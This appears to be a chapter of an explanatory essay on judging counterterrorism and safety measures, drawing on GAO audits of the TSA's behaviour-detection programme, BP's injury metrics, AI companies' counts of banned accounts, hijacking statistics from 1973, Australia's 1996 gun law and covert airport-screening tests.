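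Even at face value, the result would have been modest. From 2004 to 2008, officers referred about one boarding passenger in 13,000. If a high-risk passenger was 52 times more likely than average to be chosen, officers would still have chosen only about one high-risk passenger in 250. With the study's lowest ratio, four, they would have chosen one in 3,300. Either way, they would have done better than chance but missed more than 99% of high-risk passengers. The TSA had expanded the programme by the time of the study, so the referral rate may have been higher, but only a very large rise would change this conclusion.

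GAO found little support for SPOT in other research either. It reviewed four meta-analyses, which together combined the results of more than 400 studies of deception. People judging by behaviour correctly identified whether someone was lying 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A study of a similar airport programme in another country first found that officers who chose passengers by behaviour sent more of them for further questioning than officers who chose at random. When the researchers matched the comparison passengers by physical appearance, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the first result was due more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

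### Pressure to raise the count

Staff who know that managers are watching a number may change their work to increase it. After allegations of profiling at Newark airport, TSA investigators found that officers widely believed a high number of referrals led to promotion, though they found no evidence of a formal quota. Most officers complained that their managers cared only about increasing referrals and calls to the police. The investigators concluded that profiling had occurred on a limited basis, and the TSA fired one manager.

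Officers in Boston made similar complaints in 2012. Some said colleagues were choosing passengers by ethnic or racial appearance to raise the number of police referrals. The department's inspector general found no sign that officers had racially profiled passengers to meet quotas but did find evidence of "appearance profiling". The Intercept (2015), which published leaked SPOT records from one airport, quoted a former officer who said he and his colleagues "started rounding up all the Mexicans" because undocumented immigrants often showed the signs of nervousness that officers were looking for.

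It is not clear how common this was. GAO interviewed 25 randomly selected officers, of whom 20 said they had not seen profiling and five said it was happening at their airports. GAO could not check because the SPOT database had no field for a passenger's race. In August 2012, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered that supervisors stop judging officers by high numbers of referrals or arrests. If some officers had been looking for immigration offences because those produced arrests, the 39% share partly reflects what the TSA was rewarding.

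### The department's reply and the end of the programme

In 2013 GAO recommended that the TSA limit spending on behaviour detection until it had scientific evidence for it. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, arguing that GAO had used different statistical methods from the contractor that studied the programme and had reached misleading conclusions. GAO answered that it had repeated the contractor's analysis with the same methods and then extended it to the full sample. The contractor had reported that 14 of 41 signs were associated with high-risk passengers. GAO found 18, but it also found that, on at least one of the study's measures, 20 signs were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. The study used several measures, so a sign could be in both groups. GAO considered the underlying records too unreliable to settle the matter.

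The department also said that laboratory research on lying did not apply to airports. This objection has some force, since a student lying in an experiment has much less to lose than an attacker, but GAO's review included studies of high-stakes situations such as police interviews with an accused murderer. The department's claim that SPOT looked for fear and stress, not lies or terrorism, contradicted the TSA's own plans. The department also warned that removing one layer of security might weaken the others. GAO replied that the TSA had never measured what this layer contributed, so nobody knew what would be lost by removing it.

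Congress then withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. In its budget requests for fiscal years 2016 and 2017, the department sought funding for fewer behaviour-detection officers, a saving of about $72 million according to GAO. In fiscal year 2017 the TSA ended the stand-alone programme and moved the remaining officers into ordinary screening.

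The TSA had meanwhile cut its list of signs to 36 and offered 178 sources to support them. In GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), auditors accepted only three as valid evidence, covering eight of the signs. More than three-quarters of the sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. The practice continued after the programme ended. HSToday reports that the TSA began training ordinary screeners to use the revised list in August 2017.

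GAO found that after ten years of developing the programme, the TSA could not demonstrate a benefit, and the agency did not have the records to do so. None of this shows that watching passengers is useless. GAO also found that the TSA had no data on the effectiveness of its air marshals, another expensive measure from after 2001.

### Accident-free days in the oil industry

Companies that handle dangerous materials have made a similar mistake with injury counts. On 23 March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant. Flammable liquid escaped, its vapour caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's American refineries and reported in 2007 that the company had taken falling personal-injury rates as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires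 and explosions.

Most workplace injuries come from falls, strains and cuts. Handrails, gloves and lifting training can reduce them without affecting whether a tower overfills. Careless management can cause both kinds of accident, but BP had no good evidence that the link was strong enough to judge the risk of one from the rate of the other.

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began one of the largest oil spills in history. Managers from BP, which had leased the rig, and Transocean, which owned it, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury (one that keeps a worker off the job).

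The crew's record may have been a real achievement. Serious falls would otherwise happen fairly often on a busy rig, so seven years without one is good evidence that the crew was preventing them. The record is very weak evidence about blowouts, which are so rare that most rigs would go seven years without one even if their crews took unnecessary risks. An injury-free record can also put pressure on people to preserve it. A worker may not report an injury if colleagues would lose a celebration or a bonus, and a supervisor can avoid recording a lost-time injury by giving the injured worker a desk job.

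### Accounts banned by AI companies

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned and operations they have disrupted, such as fraud, hacking and covert political influence. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Such reports can help other companies and the police recognise the same methods, and the case descriptions are evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen.

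The number of bans has the same weakness as the number of guns when used to measure how well a company's safeguards work. It equals the number of abusive accounts multiplied by the share the company detects. If bans double, twice as many criminals may be using the model, or the company may have found a better way to catch them. A company that did not look for misuse would report no bans.

Counts of banned accounts are also less meaningful than counts of seized guns, because a banned user can open another account. A company could record 50 bans against one fraudster who is still using its model. Someone who stops opening new accounts may switch to another company's model or to one that runs on a private computer, which would be displacement. To judge the effect of bans, an outsider would need to know how many people the company removed for good, how much harm they would have done with its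 model and how much they went on to do without it.

A company could also raise its count by banning innocent users. Anthropic publishes how many appeals it receives against its bans and how many succeed, which gives some indication of wrongful bans but leaves out people who do not appeal. Neither number helps to estimate how much misuse the company failed to notice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts of incidents involving their own AI agents raise a separate difficulty, because each company is reporting on the behaviour of its own product.

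### When a count is informative

A count is much easier to interpret when the number of attempts is known. If authorised testers carry 100 mock weapons to checkpoints and screeners find 60, the detection rate for those weapons is about 60%. An AI company can similarly have testers open accounts and attempt fraud, then count how many attempts its systems catch. Such results apply only to attempts like the testers' own.

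Random checks can provide the missing figure when the harm is fairly common. Suppose the TSA chose one passenger in a thousand at random after the checkpoint and searched each one thoroughly enough to find any gun. At 2024 traffic levels, that would mean about 904,000 searches. They would find about 127 missed guns if screeners were detecting only 5% of guns, and most likely none if screeners were detecting 95%. If the searches found none, the rule of three would put the number of missed guns at no more than about 3,000 for the year, which would mean screeners were detecting at least 69%. At 13 minutes each, the searches would take about 196,000 hours, or roughly 100 officers working full time for a year, compared with the 3,000 whom SPOT employed.

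Random checks would not work for attackers, who are far too rare to appear in a sample of this size. They could work for misuse of AI models if reviewers read a random sample of conversations. However, users might object to the loss of privacy, and a careful criminal would spread a harmful task over several conversations that each looked innocent.

Where neither method is practical, an agency needs evidence that its output is connected to the outcome. Doctors can judge a treatment by its effect on blood pressure because trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. The White House budget office similarly says that a federal agency using a stand-in measure must be able to demonstrate how it relates to the result the agency wants, for example with a model. GAO applied this standard to SPOT. The TSA had no evidence that arresting people with outstanding warrants made an attack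 on an aircraft less likely.

Counting foiled plots comes closer to measuring the outcome than counting arrests, but the count still has to be compared with what would have happened without the measure. American officials said in 2013 that surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 plots, but readers could not tell from that number how many of the plots investigators would have stopped without it.

A useful count at a refinery would cover events that could lead to an explosion, such as overfilled towers, leaks of flammable gas and safety valves that fail tests. The count is most reliable when instruments record these events, because workers may stop reporting leaks.

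## Comparing harm before and after a measure, and between countries

When a harm is common enough, researchers can count the harm itself instead of seizures or arrests, and compare how often it happens before and after a measure, or in places with and without one. Few people have done this for measures against terrorism. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, looked for every such comparison on behalf of the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies. Of the more than 20,000 reports on terrorism they found, only seven contained evaluations that were at least moderately rigorous.

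### Seven evaluations among 20,000 reports

The reviewers' keyword searches found 354 works that seemed to discuss an evaluation. They kept 80 after a closer look, and only 21 of those tested whether a measure was connected to an outcome. The others described how a programme ran, claimed success without testing for it, or asked people how prepared they felt for another attack. Ten of the 21 used a stronger design, such as a comparison over time that accounted for other influences. The reviewers excluded three of the ten, which were medical studies on smallpox, nerve agents and anthrax, leaving seven.

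Even these seven studies are much weaker evidence than a medical trial. The reviewers used a five-point scale on which a randomised experiment scores 5, and they accepted studies that scored about 3 because no study would have qualified if they had required experiments. They relied on work in English and had no access to secret reports, so they may have missed evaluations that governments hold. Five of the seven studies draw mainly on versions of one chronology of terrorist incidents, and the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler co-wrote three of them. Agreement among the seven is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate teams would be.

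Most of the measures showed no clear effect. Longer sentences for hijackers, fortified embassies and United Nations resolutions did not measurably reduce attacks. The American air raid on Libya in 1986 was followed in the short term by about 15 more attacks than expected, with a 95% range of 3 to 27. Airport screening was the exception, because hijackings fell clearly after it began.

Researchers have since published many more evaluations without settling much. Van Um and Pisoiu, in *Dealing with uncertainty* (2015), found that the newer work concentrated on Israeli, British and American policies and often reached contradictory results about the same measure. For example, scholars who judged American drone strikes by the number of militants killed called them a success, while others who looked at civilian deaths or recruitment by militant groups called them a failure. In 2023, Sobol and Moncrieff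 still described progress as slow. Airport screening is still well regarded, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention practices, rates it "Promising" for reducing hijackings.

### American airport screening from 1973

*The Year of the Skyjacker*, by Koerner, describes how a passenger in the United States in 1972 could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass. Very few people passed through a metal detector. From 5 January 1973 airlines had to screen every passenger and search all hand luggage. The economist William Landes studied the effect in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), counting both attempted and completed hijackings of airliners.

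| Period | US hijackings | Per year | Hijackings elsewhere | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 1.1 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 1968–1972 | 124 | 24.8 | 174 | 34.8 |
| 1973 to September 1976 | 11 | 2.9 | 56 | 14.9 |

Only one of the 11 later American hijackings happened in 1973. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) count hijackings of all flights that left American airports, including private ones. They list 20 in 1968, 39 in 1969 and two in 1973.

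Researchers could measure the change because hijackings were so frequent. At nearly 25 a year, about six weeks without one would be statistically significant by the rule of three, compared with 15 years for an attack that happens once in five years. The measure also started nationwide on a known date. Hijackings were easy to count, because an airline would almost never miss one and the Federal Aviation Administration kept a list.

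According to Dugan and colleagues, the list includes only people who got past the security gate. A man whom screeners stopped with a pistol in 1973 would not appear in it, even if he had planned to hijack a plane to Havana. The fall therefore combines people whom screening deterred and people whom it caught. Both count as harm prevented, but we cannot tell from the figures how much of the fall was due to deterrence.

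To estimate how many hijackings the measure prevented, Landes needed a counterfactual. He used the years up to 1972 to work out how the number of hijackings varied with the chance of capture, the length of prison sentences and other factors. He then projected the number for 1973 to 1976, assuming that there was no compulsory screening and that the chance of capture stayed at its 1972 level of 81%. The projection gave 52 to 71 hijackings. Only 11 happened, so he concluded that the new security had prevented between 41 and 60. (His summary puts the upper figure at 67.)

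Some commentators thought hijacking was a fad that would have faded even without tighter American security. Landes tested this by using hijackings in other countries as a measure of the fad. If American security had made no difference, American hijackings should have followed the foreign ones. The two rose and fell together to some extent, and including the foreign figures lowered his estimate of security's effect, but most of it remained.

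The table allows a cruder version of the same check. Hijackings elsewhere fell by 57% after 1972, and American ones by 88%. If American hijackings had also fallen by 57%, there would have been about 40 by September 1976 instead of 11, so screening and the other American measures would have prevented about 29. This estimate is probably too low, because other countries were also installing metal detectors, which may explain part of their fall. Landes's figure could be too high if hijackings were about to decline anyway. Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts came faster after a run of successful ones, and by late 1972 successes were becoming rare. After a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in November 1971, 17 people tried something similar, none of them after 1972, and all failed.

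Nor was screening the only change. Dugan and colleagues list six American or Cuban measures against hijacking between October 1970 and February 1973:

- Cuba made hijacking a crime (October 1970).
- The FAA ordered airlines to tighten their screening (January 1972).
- Airlines had to search anyone who fitted a profile of hijackers before boarding (August 1972).
- Metal detectors arrived at American airports (January 1973).
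- The United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial (February 1973).
- Police officers had to stand at every checkpoint (February 1973).

The metal detectors, the police and the treaty with Cuba all came within about a month, so the researchers had to treat them as a single measure. Their model implies that after February 1973, new attempts to hijack flights from American airports came at about a fifth of the rate otherwise expected, but it cannot separate the effects of the three. Landes had some evidence on the treaty's effect. The share of hijackers who wanted to go to Cuba had already fallen from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972, and an agreement with Cuba could not have deterred many of the rest.

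Hijackings later returned for a time. Dugan and colleagues count 20 from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, as many as in 1968, although the metal detectors were still in place. There were none from 1992 to 1999. Landes's data end in 1976, and his estimate of hijackings prevented covers less than four years. The later figures give reason to doubt that the same number were prevented every year afterwards.

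### Evidence that attackers changed their methods

A fall in hijackings would be a smaller gain if the same people had turned to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for this in quarterly counts of transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the number of each kind of attack from the numbers of every kind in earlier quarters, then tested whether the level shifted when a new measure began. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade incidents (in which attackers hold hostages in a building) rose. In the long run, fortifying embassies similarly reduced barricade incidents but increased assassinations.

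Sandler, Enders and Cauley had also found fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds in an earlier analysis, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990). Theory predicts such a shift. In the models that *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes, terrorists plan their campaigns after seeing what a government has done, and a group that finds one kind of attack harder has a reason to choose another.

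Lum and colleagues combined the results of several such studies. On average, screening was followed by 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, usually three months. When they averaged all the screening results, the effect was close to zero, and they wrote that the benefits and harms cancelled out.

That conclusion is hard to support because the combined figure is the average change across different kinds of attack, not the change in the total. If hijackings fell by six and kidnappings, bombings and assassinations each rose by seven, the total would rise by 15, but the average change would be under four. In the studies, a hijacking with 200 hostages and a bomb that hurts nobody also each count as one event. To find out whether screening reduced harm overall, a researcher would have to add up deaths and injuries across all kinds of attack. The reviewers warn that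 their averages are for illustration only.

Most American hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba or a ransom, and someone trying to reach Cuba had no reason to kidnap a diplomat instead. Only terrorists would plausibly have switched to other kinds of attack, and Dugan and colleagues found just five terrorist hijackings from American airports in the years up to 1985. The large fall in American hijackings and the worldwide rise in other attacks therefore mostly involve different people. A country could have prevented dozens of hijackings by fugitives and extortionists even if terrorists switched methods.

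Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings by transnational terrorists, while Dugan and colleagues found no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. The second study had too few terrorist cases to show whether the detectors worked, so its result is not evidence that they had no effect. Its best estimate, based on 123 cases, is a 47% fall, with a 95% range from a 76% fall to a 17% rise.

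### Australia's gun law of 1996

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people and wounded 23 at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within months the Australian government and the states agreed on the National Firearms Agreement, which banned semi-automatic rifles and made gun laws uniform across the country. The authorities bought back and destroyed more than a million firearms, perhaps a third of those in private hands, according to the University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018).

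Australia's record on mass shootings before and after its 1996 National Firearms Agreement looks as clear as the one for hijackings. The country had 13 mass shootings in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and none in the following 22. At the old rate of 0.72 a year, it would have had about 16 more. In *Fatal firearm incidents before and after Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement*, Chapman, Stewart and colleagues (2018) tested whether the difference could be due to chance. They calculated that a contrast this large had a one in 200,000 chance of occurring if the underlying rate had not changed.

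The method used earlier for uncertain base rates provides a check on this calculation. If the rate never changed, each of the 13 shootings was equally likely to fall anywhere in the 40 years, so the chance that all 13 fell in the first 18 years is (18/40)¹³, or about one in 32,000. A likelihood-ratio test, another standard method, gives about one in 190,000, close to the published figure. If Port Arthur is left out because it prompted the law, the first method gives about one in 14,500. All three results indicate that the rate almost certainly fell, if the assumptions hold.

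The university described the result as the odds that the absence of shootings was "due to chance", which is a common misreading. One in 200,000 is the probability of such a record if the rate of shootings had stayed the same. It doesn't measure how likely it is that the law failed, because the rate could have fallen for some other reason.

One assumption behind the one-in-200,000 figure is that the shootings were independent. Mass killers sometimes imitate one another, and if one shooting makes the next more likely, 13 shootings are weaker evidence than 13 independent events would be. If, for illustration, they came in four clusters, each started by one person whom others copied, the chance that all four fell before the law would be (18/40)⁴, or about 4%. That is still unlikely, but far more likely than one in 200,000. The New Daily (2018) reports that some scholars and members of the gun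 lobby made a similar objection, that rare events can bunch together in one decade and be absent from the next.

Chapman and colleagues also chose to count only shootings with at least five deaths and to start 18 years before the law. The Truth About Guns, an American gun-rights site, complained that they justified neither choice. A surge of mass shootings had led to the law, as Chapman acknowledges in a later reply to critics, so a short window could exaggerate the normal rate. A longer window weakens the result but does not overturn it. InQueensland's *Why are we so deeply distressed by mass killings* (2024) cites a study that found 14 mass shootings between 1964 and 2014. If all 14 came before the law, the chance of the quiet period that followed would be about one in 1,300.

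*Mass shootings and firearm control* (2020), a draft from the Australian Institute of Criminology, notes that some states, mainly Victoria, had already tightened their laws before 1996, after massacres in Melbourne and Sydney. They extended registration from handguns to rifles and shotguns and restricted some military-style weapons. Shootings continued, so those laws may have been too weak, or they may have taken years to work, so that their effect appeared to come from the 1996 agreement. That agreement combined a ban, a buyback and uniform rules, and the count of shootings cannot show which mattered most.

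### The comparison with New Zealand

New Zealand is the obvious comparison because it resembles Australia in history and income but kept many of the guns that Australia banned. McPhedran and Baker compared the two countries in *Mass shootings in Australia and New Zealand* (2011), the only paper on the question that Gun Watch (2013), an American gun-advocacy blog, had been able to find. New Zealand had not had a mass shooting since 1997 either, even without such a law, so they argued that there was little reason to credit Australia's law for the absence of mass shootings there.

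The combined figures for Australia and New Zealand are consistent with a change shared by both countries. Alpers (1997), in *Eleven Years of Mass Gun Killings in Australia and New Zealand, 1987-97*, counted 15 mass shootings in the two countries. Alpers (2016), in *Mass Gun Killings in Australia and New Zealand, 1987-2015*, counted 17. If the two counts used the same definition, only two more mass shootings occurred in the 18 years from 1998 to 2015.

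New Zealand is a weak comparison group, however, because its population is only about a fifth of Australia's. At Australia's old rate per person, New Zealand would have had about one mass shooting every seven years. Even if nothing had changed, it would have had a 13% chance of none in the 14 years between its last mass shooting and McPhedran and Baker's paper. Luck can therefore explain a quiet period there much more easily than one in Australia. New Zealand had also restricted military-style semi-automatic guns in 1992, so it had a measure of its own.

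Researchers can get more events by counting all firearm homicides. A later paper by McPhedran, Baker and Singh did this for Australia, Canada and New Zealand over two decades and found the largest decline in New Zealand. This is evidence that something other than Australia's law was reducing gun violence in similar countries. It is weaker evidence about mass shootings, because most gun homicides have one victim, and a ban on rapid-fire weapons would probably affect those least. Researchers on both sides had also taken positions before they did the research. The paper lists McPhedran's affiliation as the International Coalition for Women in Shooting and Hunting, and Chapman had campaigned for tighter gun laws before 1996.

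### The shootings since 2018

Australia's run without a mass shooting ended in May 2018, two months after the university announced the result, when a man shot dead six members of his family near Margaret River in Western Australia. The law had therefore not stopped mass shootings altogether, but the statistical argument barely changed, since one shooting in 22 years is still far below the 16 expected. A gunman in Darwin killed four people in 2019, which counts as a mass shooting under a threshold of four deaths but not under Chapman's threshold of five.

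In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. *The Christchurch mosque shooting, the media, and subsequent gun control reform* (Every-Palmer, Cunningham and colleagues, 2020) describes New Zealand's gun laws until then as comparatively lax. The attack ended the quiet period on which McPhedran and Baker had relied, and supporters of the Australian law could cite it as the kind of event that the law prevents. But it is a single event, and a 22-year quiet period in a small country was never strong evidence either way.

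The Christchurch gunman was an Australian who had moved to New Zealand. If he moved partly because guns were easier to get there, the attack was partly displaced from Australia, and New Zealand is not an independent comparison for judging Australia's gun law. Counts of shootings don't show why he moved. Attackers may also switch to other methods. In 2017 a driver killed six people with a stolen car in Bourke Street, Melbourne, and counts of shootings leave out such attacks.

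In December 2025 a father and son attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney with pipe bombs, rifles and shotguns and killed 15 people, according to *Lies, damned lies and guns in Australia*, a post on the personal blog First Toil, Then the Grave. It was the deadliest shooting in Australia since Port Arthur, and it showed that the law had not made such attacks impossible. If Bondi and Margaret River are the only shootings since 1996 to pass the threshold of five deaths, Australia has had two in nearly 30 years, compared with about 21 expected at the old rate. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so uneven a record would be about one in 7,000.

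The comparison with New Zealand has not become clearer. Since 1997, New Zealand has had one such shooting and Australia has had two. If the risk per person were the same in both countries, there would be a 42% chance that at least one of the three happened in New Zealand. The comparison looks worse for New Zealand when measured by deaths, with 51 there and 21 in Australia, but almost all of that difference comes from one attack.

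The rate of mass shootings in Australia very probably fell after 1996. The law is a reasonable explanation because it removed many of the weapons that had made such shootings so deadly. Alpers found that 61% of the victims in Australia and New Zealand from 1987 to 1997 died in shootings that involved a military-style semi-automatic gun. But the evidence that the law caused the fall is weaker than the evidence that the rate fell, and New Zealand is too small for a comparison to show whether the law was the cause.

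### Introducing a measure in stages

The hijacking study is more convincing than the Australian one mainly because it had more events and a larger comparison group, though it is still limited because several measures began together in early 1973. A government can deal with that problem by introducing a measure in stages and choosing the order at random, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. In the Gambia in the late 1980s, vaccination teams began giving infants the hepatitis B vaccine in different areas at different times, in random order, so that researchers could compare children in areas with and without the vaccine. Every area was using the vaccine by the end, although infants born before their area started did not receive it later.

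The government could have tested airport screening in the same way. Suppose that in January 1973 it had had only enough metal detectors for half the airports, had chosen that half by lot, and had equipped the rest in July. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 12 hijackings in those six months, six from each half. If there had been none from the airports with detectors and six from the others, the probability of all six falling in the second group by luck would have been one in 64. The treaty with Cuba and any fading of a fad for hijacking would not have confused the result, because they would have affected both groups of airports equally.

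Hijackers might have driven to an airport that had no metal detectors. Comparing airports with and without screening would then exaggerate its benefit, because screening would have moved some hijackings to the unscreened airports. Researchers could check by comparing the unscreened airports with their own earlier record. If those airports usually had six hijackings in half a year and now had 12, while the screened airports had none, screening would have moved the hijackings instead of preventing them. Comparing airports would not reveal a switch to kidnapping, so researchers would still have to count other attacks.

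Officials might object that it is wrong to leave some passengers unprotected for the sake of an experiment. This objection is strong when a government could protect everyone at once, but much weaker when equipment and trained staff arrive gradually, because some airports then have to wait anyway. Sending equipment first to the airports that seem most dangerous may be the better policy, but it makes evaluation harder because those airports differ from the rest.

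Other countries installed metal detectors at different times during the 1970s, which was close to a staged introduction. Dugan and colleagues had no data on those countries' security policies. With a list of installation dates, researchers could have tested whether hijackings fell in each country when its detectors arrived. The order was not random, and countries with more hijackings may have acted sooner. But a fad or a treaty with Cuba would not easily explain hijackings falling in each country as it installed detectors.

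Introducing a measure in some places before others cannot help researchers judge its effect when the harm is very rare. Australia had about 0.72 mass shootings a year before 1996, across all eight states and territories. If the government had introduced its gun law in stages over two years, researchers would have expected one or two shootings in that time, too few to compare places with and without the law.

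## Covert tests of airport screening

When real attacks are too rare to show whether a security measure works, a government can stage its own tests. In a covert test of airport screening, a tester poses as a passenger and tries to carry a gun or a simulated bomb past screeners who do not know about the test. Because analysts know how many weapons the testers carried and how many the screeners caught, they can calculate the miss rate, which they cannot do from a count of seized guns.

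A modest number of tests gives a useful estimate. If screeners miss 35 of 70 test weapons, the 95% range for the miss rate runs from about 38% to 62%. If they miss 140 of 280, it narrows to about 44% to 56%. The TSA ran about 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017. By comparison, it could take a century of counting real attacks to detect that a measure had halved them.

### The results of 2015 and 2017

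In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss rate of 96% (95% confidence interval roughly 88% to 99%). The testers worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whose office audits the TSA.

That range accounts only for chance and assumes the 70 tests were independent. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* reports that the tests covered 15 airports. If the testers used the same few devices at all of them, the 70 attempts are much stronger evidence about those devices than about others. Outsiders cannot check, because the government classifies the results. In *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA’s Security Operations*, Bumgardner (2019), a senior auditor in the inspector general's office, told a House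 committee that the 2015 audit covered body scanners, their software and the screeners who respond to their alarms. The 96% may therefore describe weapons hidden under clothing better than weapons in bags.

After the leak, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Jeh Johnson, ordered a mass retraining of screeners and an overhaul of procedures. The inspector general's testers returned in 2017, visiting 20 airports. *TSA Airport Checks Are ‘Disturbingly’ Bad at Spotting Weapons* (Bach, 2017) cites an ABC News source who put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%, and calls this an improvement. The difference is unlikely to be luck. If the testers had again made 70 attempts and succeeded in 56, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time. But the 2017 audit covered checkpoint equipment and screening in general, so the testers may have carried things that were easier to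 find. To learn whether the retraining worked, the department would have had to repeat the 2015 tests with the same devices.

In 2014, the inspector general's office repeated its 2009 audit of checked-baggage screening and found that the TSA had not improved, although the agency had spent $540 million on baggage-screening equipment and $11 million on training in between. This comparison is more useful than a single miss rate because it helps show whether the spending achieved anything.

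The inspector general's office has publicly described the causes only in general terms. Bumgardner blamed people who became complacent or failed to think critically, procedures that were vague or open to interpretation, and technology that could not do what the TSA needed. He did not say how much each contributed. The relative contributions matter for choosing a remedy, because retraining screeners does not help if the scanner cannot detect the weapon.

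The TSA did not dispute the results. In 2015 the inspector general, John Roth, told a House subcommittee that the agency was not surprised, because its internal tests had shown similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. In 2017 the agency agreed with the findings and promised to carry out the eight recommendations "aggressively", according to International Airport Review. The agency had already begun trials of CT scanners, which build a three-dimensional image of a bag, and had just announced another $4 million for them. By June 2019, 21 months after the audit, it had completed one of the eight recommendations.

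### The TSA's tests of its own screeners

Two groups of testers who reach the same result are more convincing than one, but only if both keep their tests secret. Leaks have been a recurring problem. Defense Daily reports that in 2006, TSA officials compromised the inspector general's tests of airport access controls by telling field staff about the testers' methods and even describing one of the testers.

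GAO examined the TSA's own programme in 2019 and found that two offices ran tests to very different standards. The Inspection office, which looks for weaknesses anywhere in the system, had redesigned its tests in 2016. It chose airports of different sizes and regions at random, but mostly larger ones, where the TSA considers an attack more likely. Experts built every test item to the same design, and testers had detailed cover stories. The office told an airport's security director only just before a test began. It tested several checkpoints at once and then left, because word spreads among screeners. For one scenario, a bomb in carry-on luggage, it ran 280 tests.

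The other office, Security Operations, tested whether screeners followed procedures. Staff at each airport ran most of these tests with locally recruited testers, and teams from headquarters repeated some of them as a check. In each of the three six-month periods that GAO analysed, the local teams reported higher detection rates at checkpoints than the headquarters teams did. The gap, whose size is secret, exceeded the TSA's own limit for reliable results each time.

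Screeners passed every local test that GAO's auditors watched and failed many of the headquarters tests. The auditors found some likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests routinely stood at the checkpoint while they took place. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because officials used the same bag every time. About 80 local teams also assembled their own test bags, partly from items they had bought, so some bags were probably easier to spot than others.

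When GAO published its findings in 2019, the TSA was still reporting the local teams' detection rates to the White House budget office as a quarterly performance measure. An official who relied on those rates would have thought the checkpoints safer than they were. The TSA later reviewed both sets of results and concluded that neither was reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it replaced them with a programme called Index Testing, which tracks detection rates for particular items over time at selected airports.

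The two offices also chose threats differently. The Inspection office used current intelligence and tested only attacks that would kill people. Security Operations relied mainly on its managers' judgement about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. The TSA's risk assessment for 2016 listed 20 ways to attack through the lanes for PreCheck, a programme that gives vetted travellers lighter screening. But only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations used in 2017 involved such a lane. A high detection rate on those scenarios would have been weak evidence that screeners could catch an attacker who had joined PreCheck.

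The TSA was slow to fix the weaknesses its testers found. In 2015 it set up a process for assigning each weakness to an office to deal with it. By September 2018 the Inspection office had submitted nine weaknesses, three of them in passenger or baggage screening. The TSA had closed one, after two years, because the responsible office had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years, and three of those had waited four, five and seven months for an office to take charge. TSA officials blamed the delays on leadership changes and the complexity of some threats, and said they had put interim precautions in place. GAO pointed out that the process had no deadlines.

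Test results sometimes led to quick changes. In early 2016 an analysis of failures showed that screeners struggled to judge from X-ray images whether certain kinds of object were a threat. The TSA tried a new procedure at a number of airports, in which passengers took electronics larger than a phone out of their bags. Detection improved in the trial, and the agency adopted the procedure nationwide. It never ran such a trial before requiring passengers to remove their shoes.

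### The shoe rule from start to end

The TSA made shoe removal compulsory in August 2006, more than four years after Richard Reid's failed bombing, and screeners X-rayed the shoes along with the bags. No published test compared how often screeners found a shoe bomb before and after the change, and the rule applied nationwide, so there was no comparison group.

The shoe-removal rule did not cover everyone for long. PreCheck passengers keep their shoes on, and from 2012 the TSA expanded lighter screening to nearly half of all travellers. For a time it also sent randomly chosen passengers through the PreCheck lanes without assessing their risk. For much of the time the rule was in force, someone with a bomb in a shoe therefore had some chance of getting through without taking it off.

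The Department of Homeland Security ended the rule on 8 July 2025. The department said the change would shorten queues without reducing security, because of better technology and other layers of protection, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). A source briefed on the decision told CBS News that nobody had directly consulted the TSA before the announcement. It remains unclear how much testing or analysis preceded the change.

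The inspector general's testers then went through the checkpoints with simulated weapons. On 26 August, seven weeks after the change, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent the department's secretary, Kristi Noem, an urgent letter about the results. The letter and the full report are secret, but the Wall Street Journal reported that some of the TSA's body scanners cannot scan shoes. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, quotes the newspaper's account that the change had "inadvertently created a new security vulnerability".

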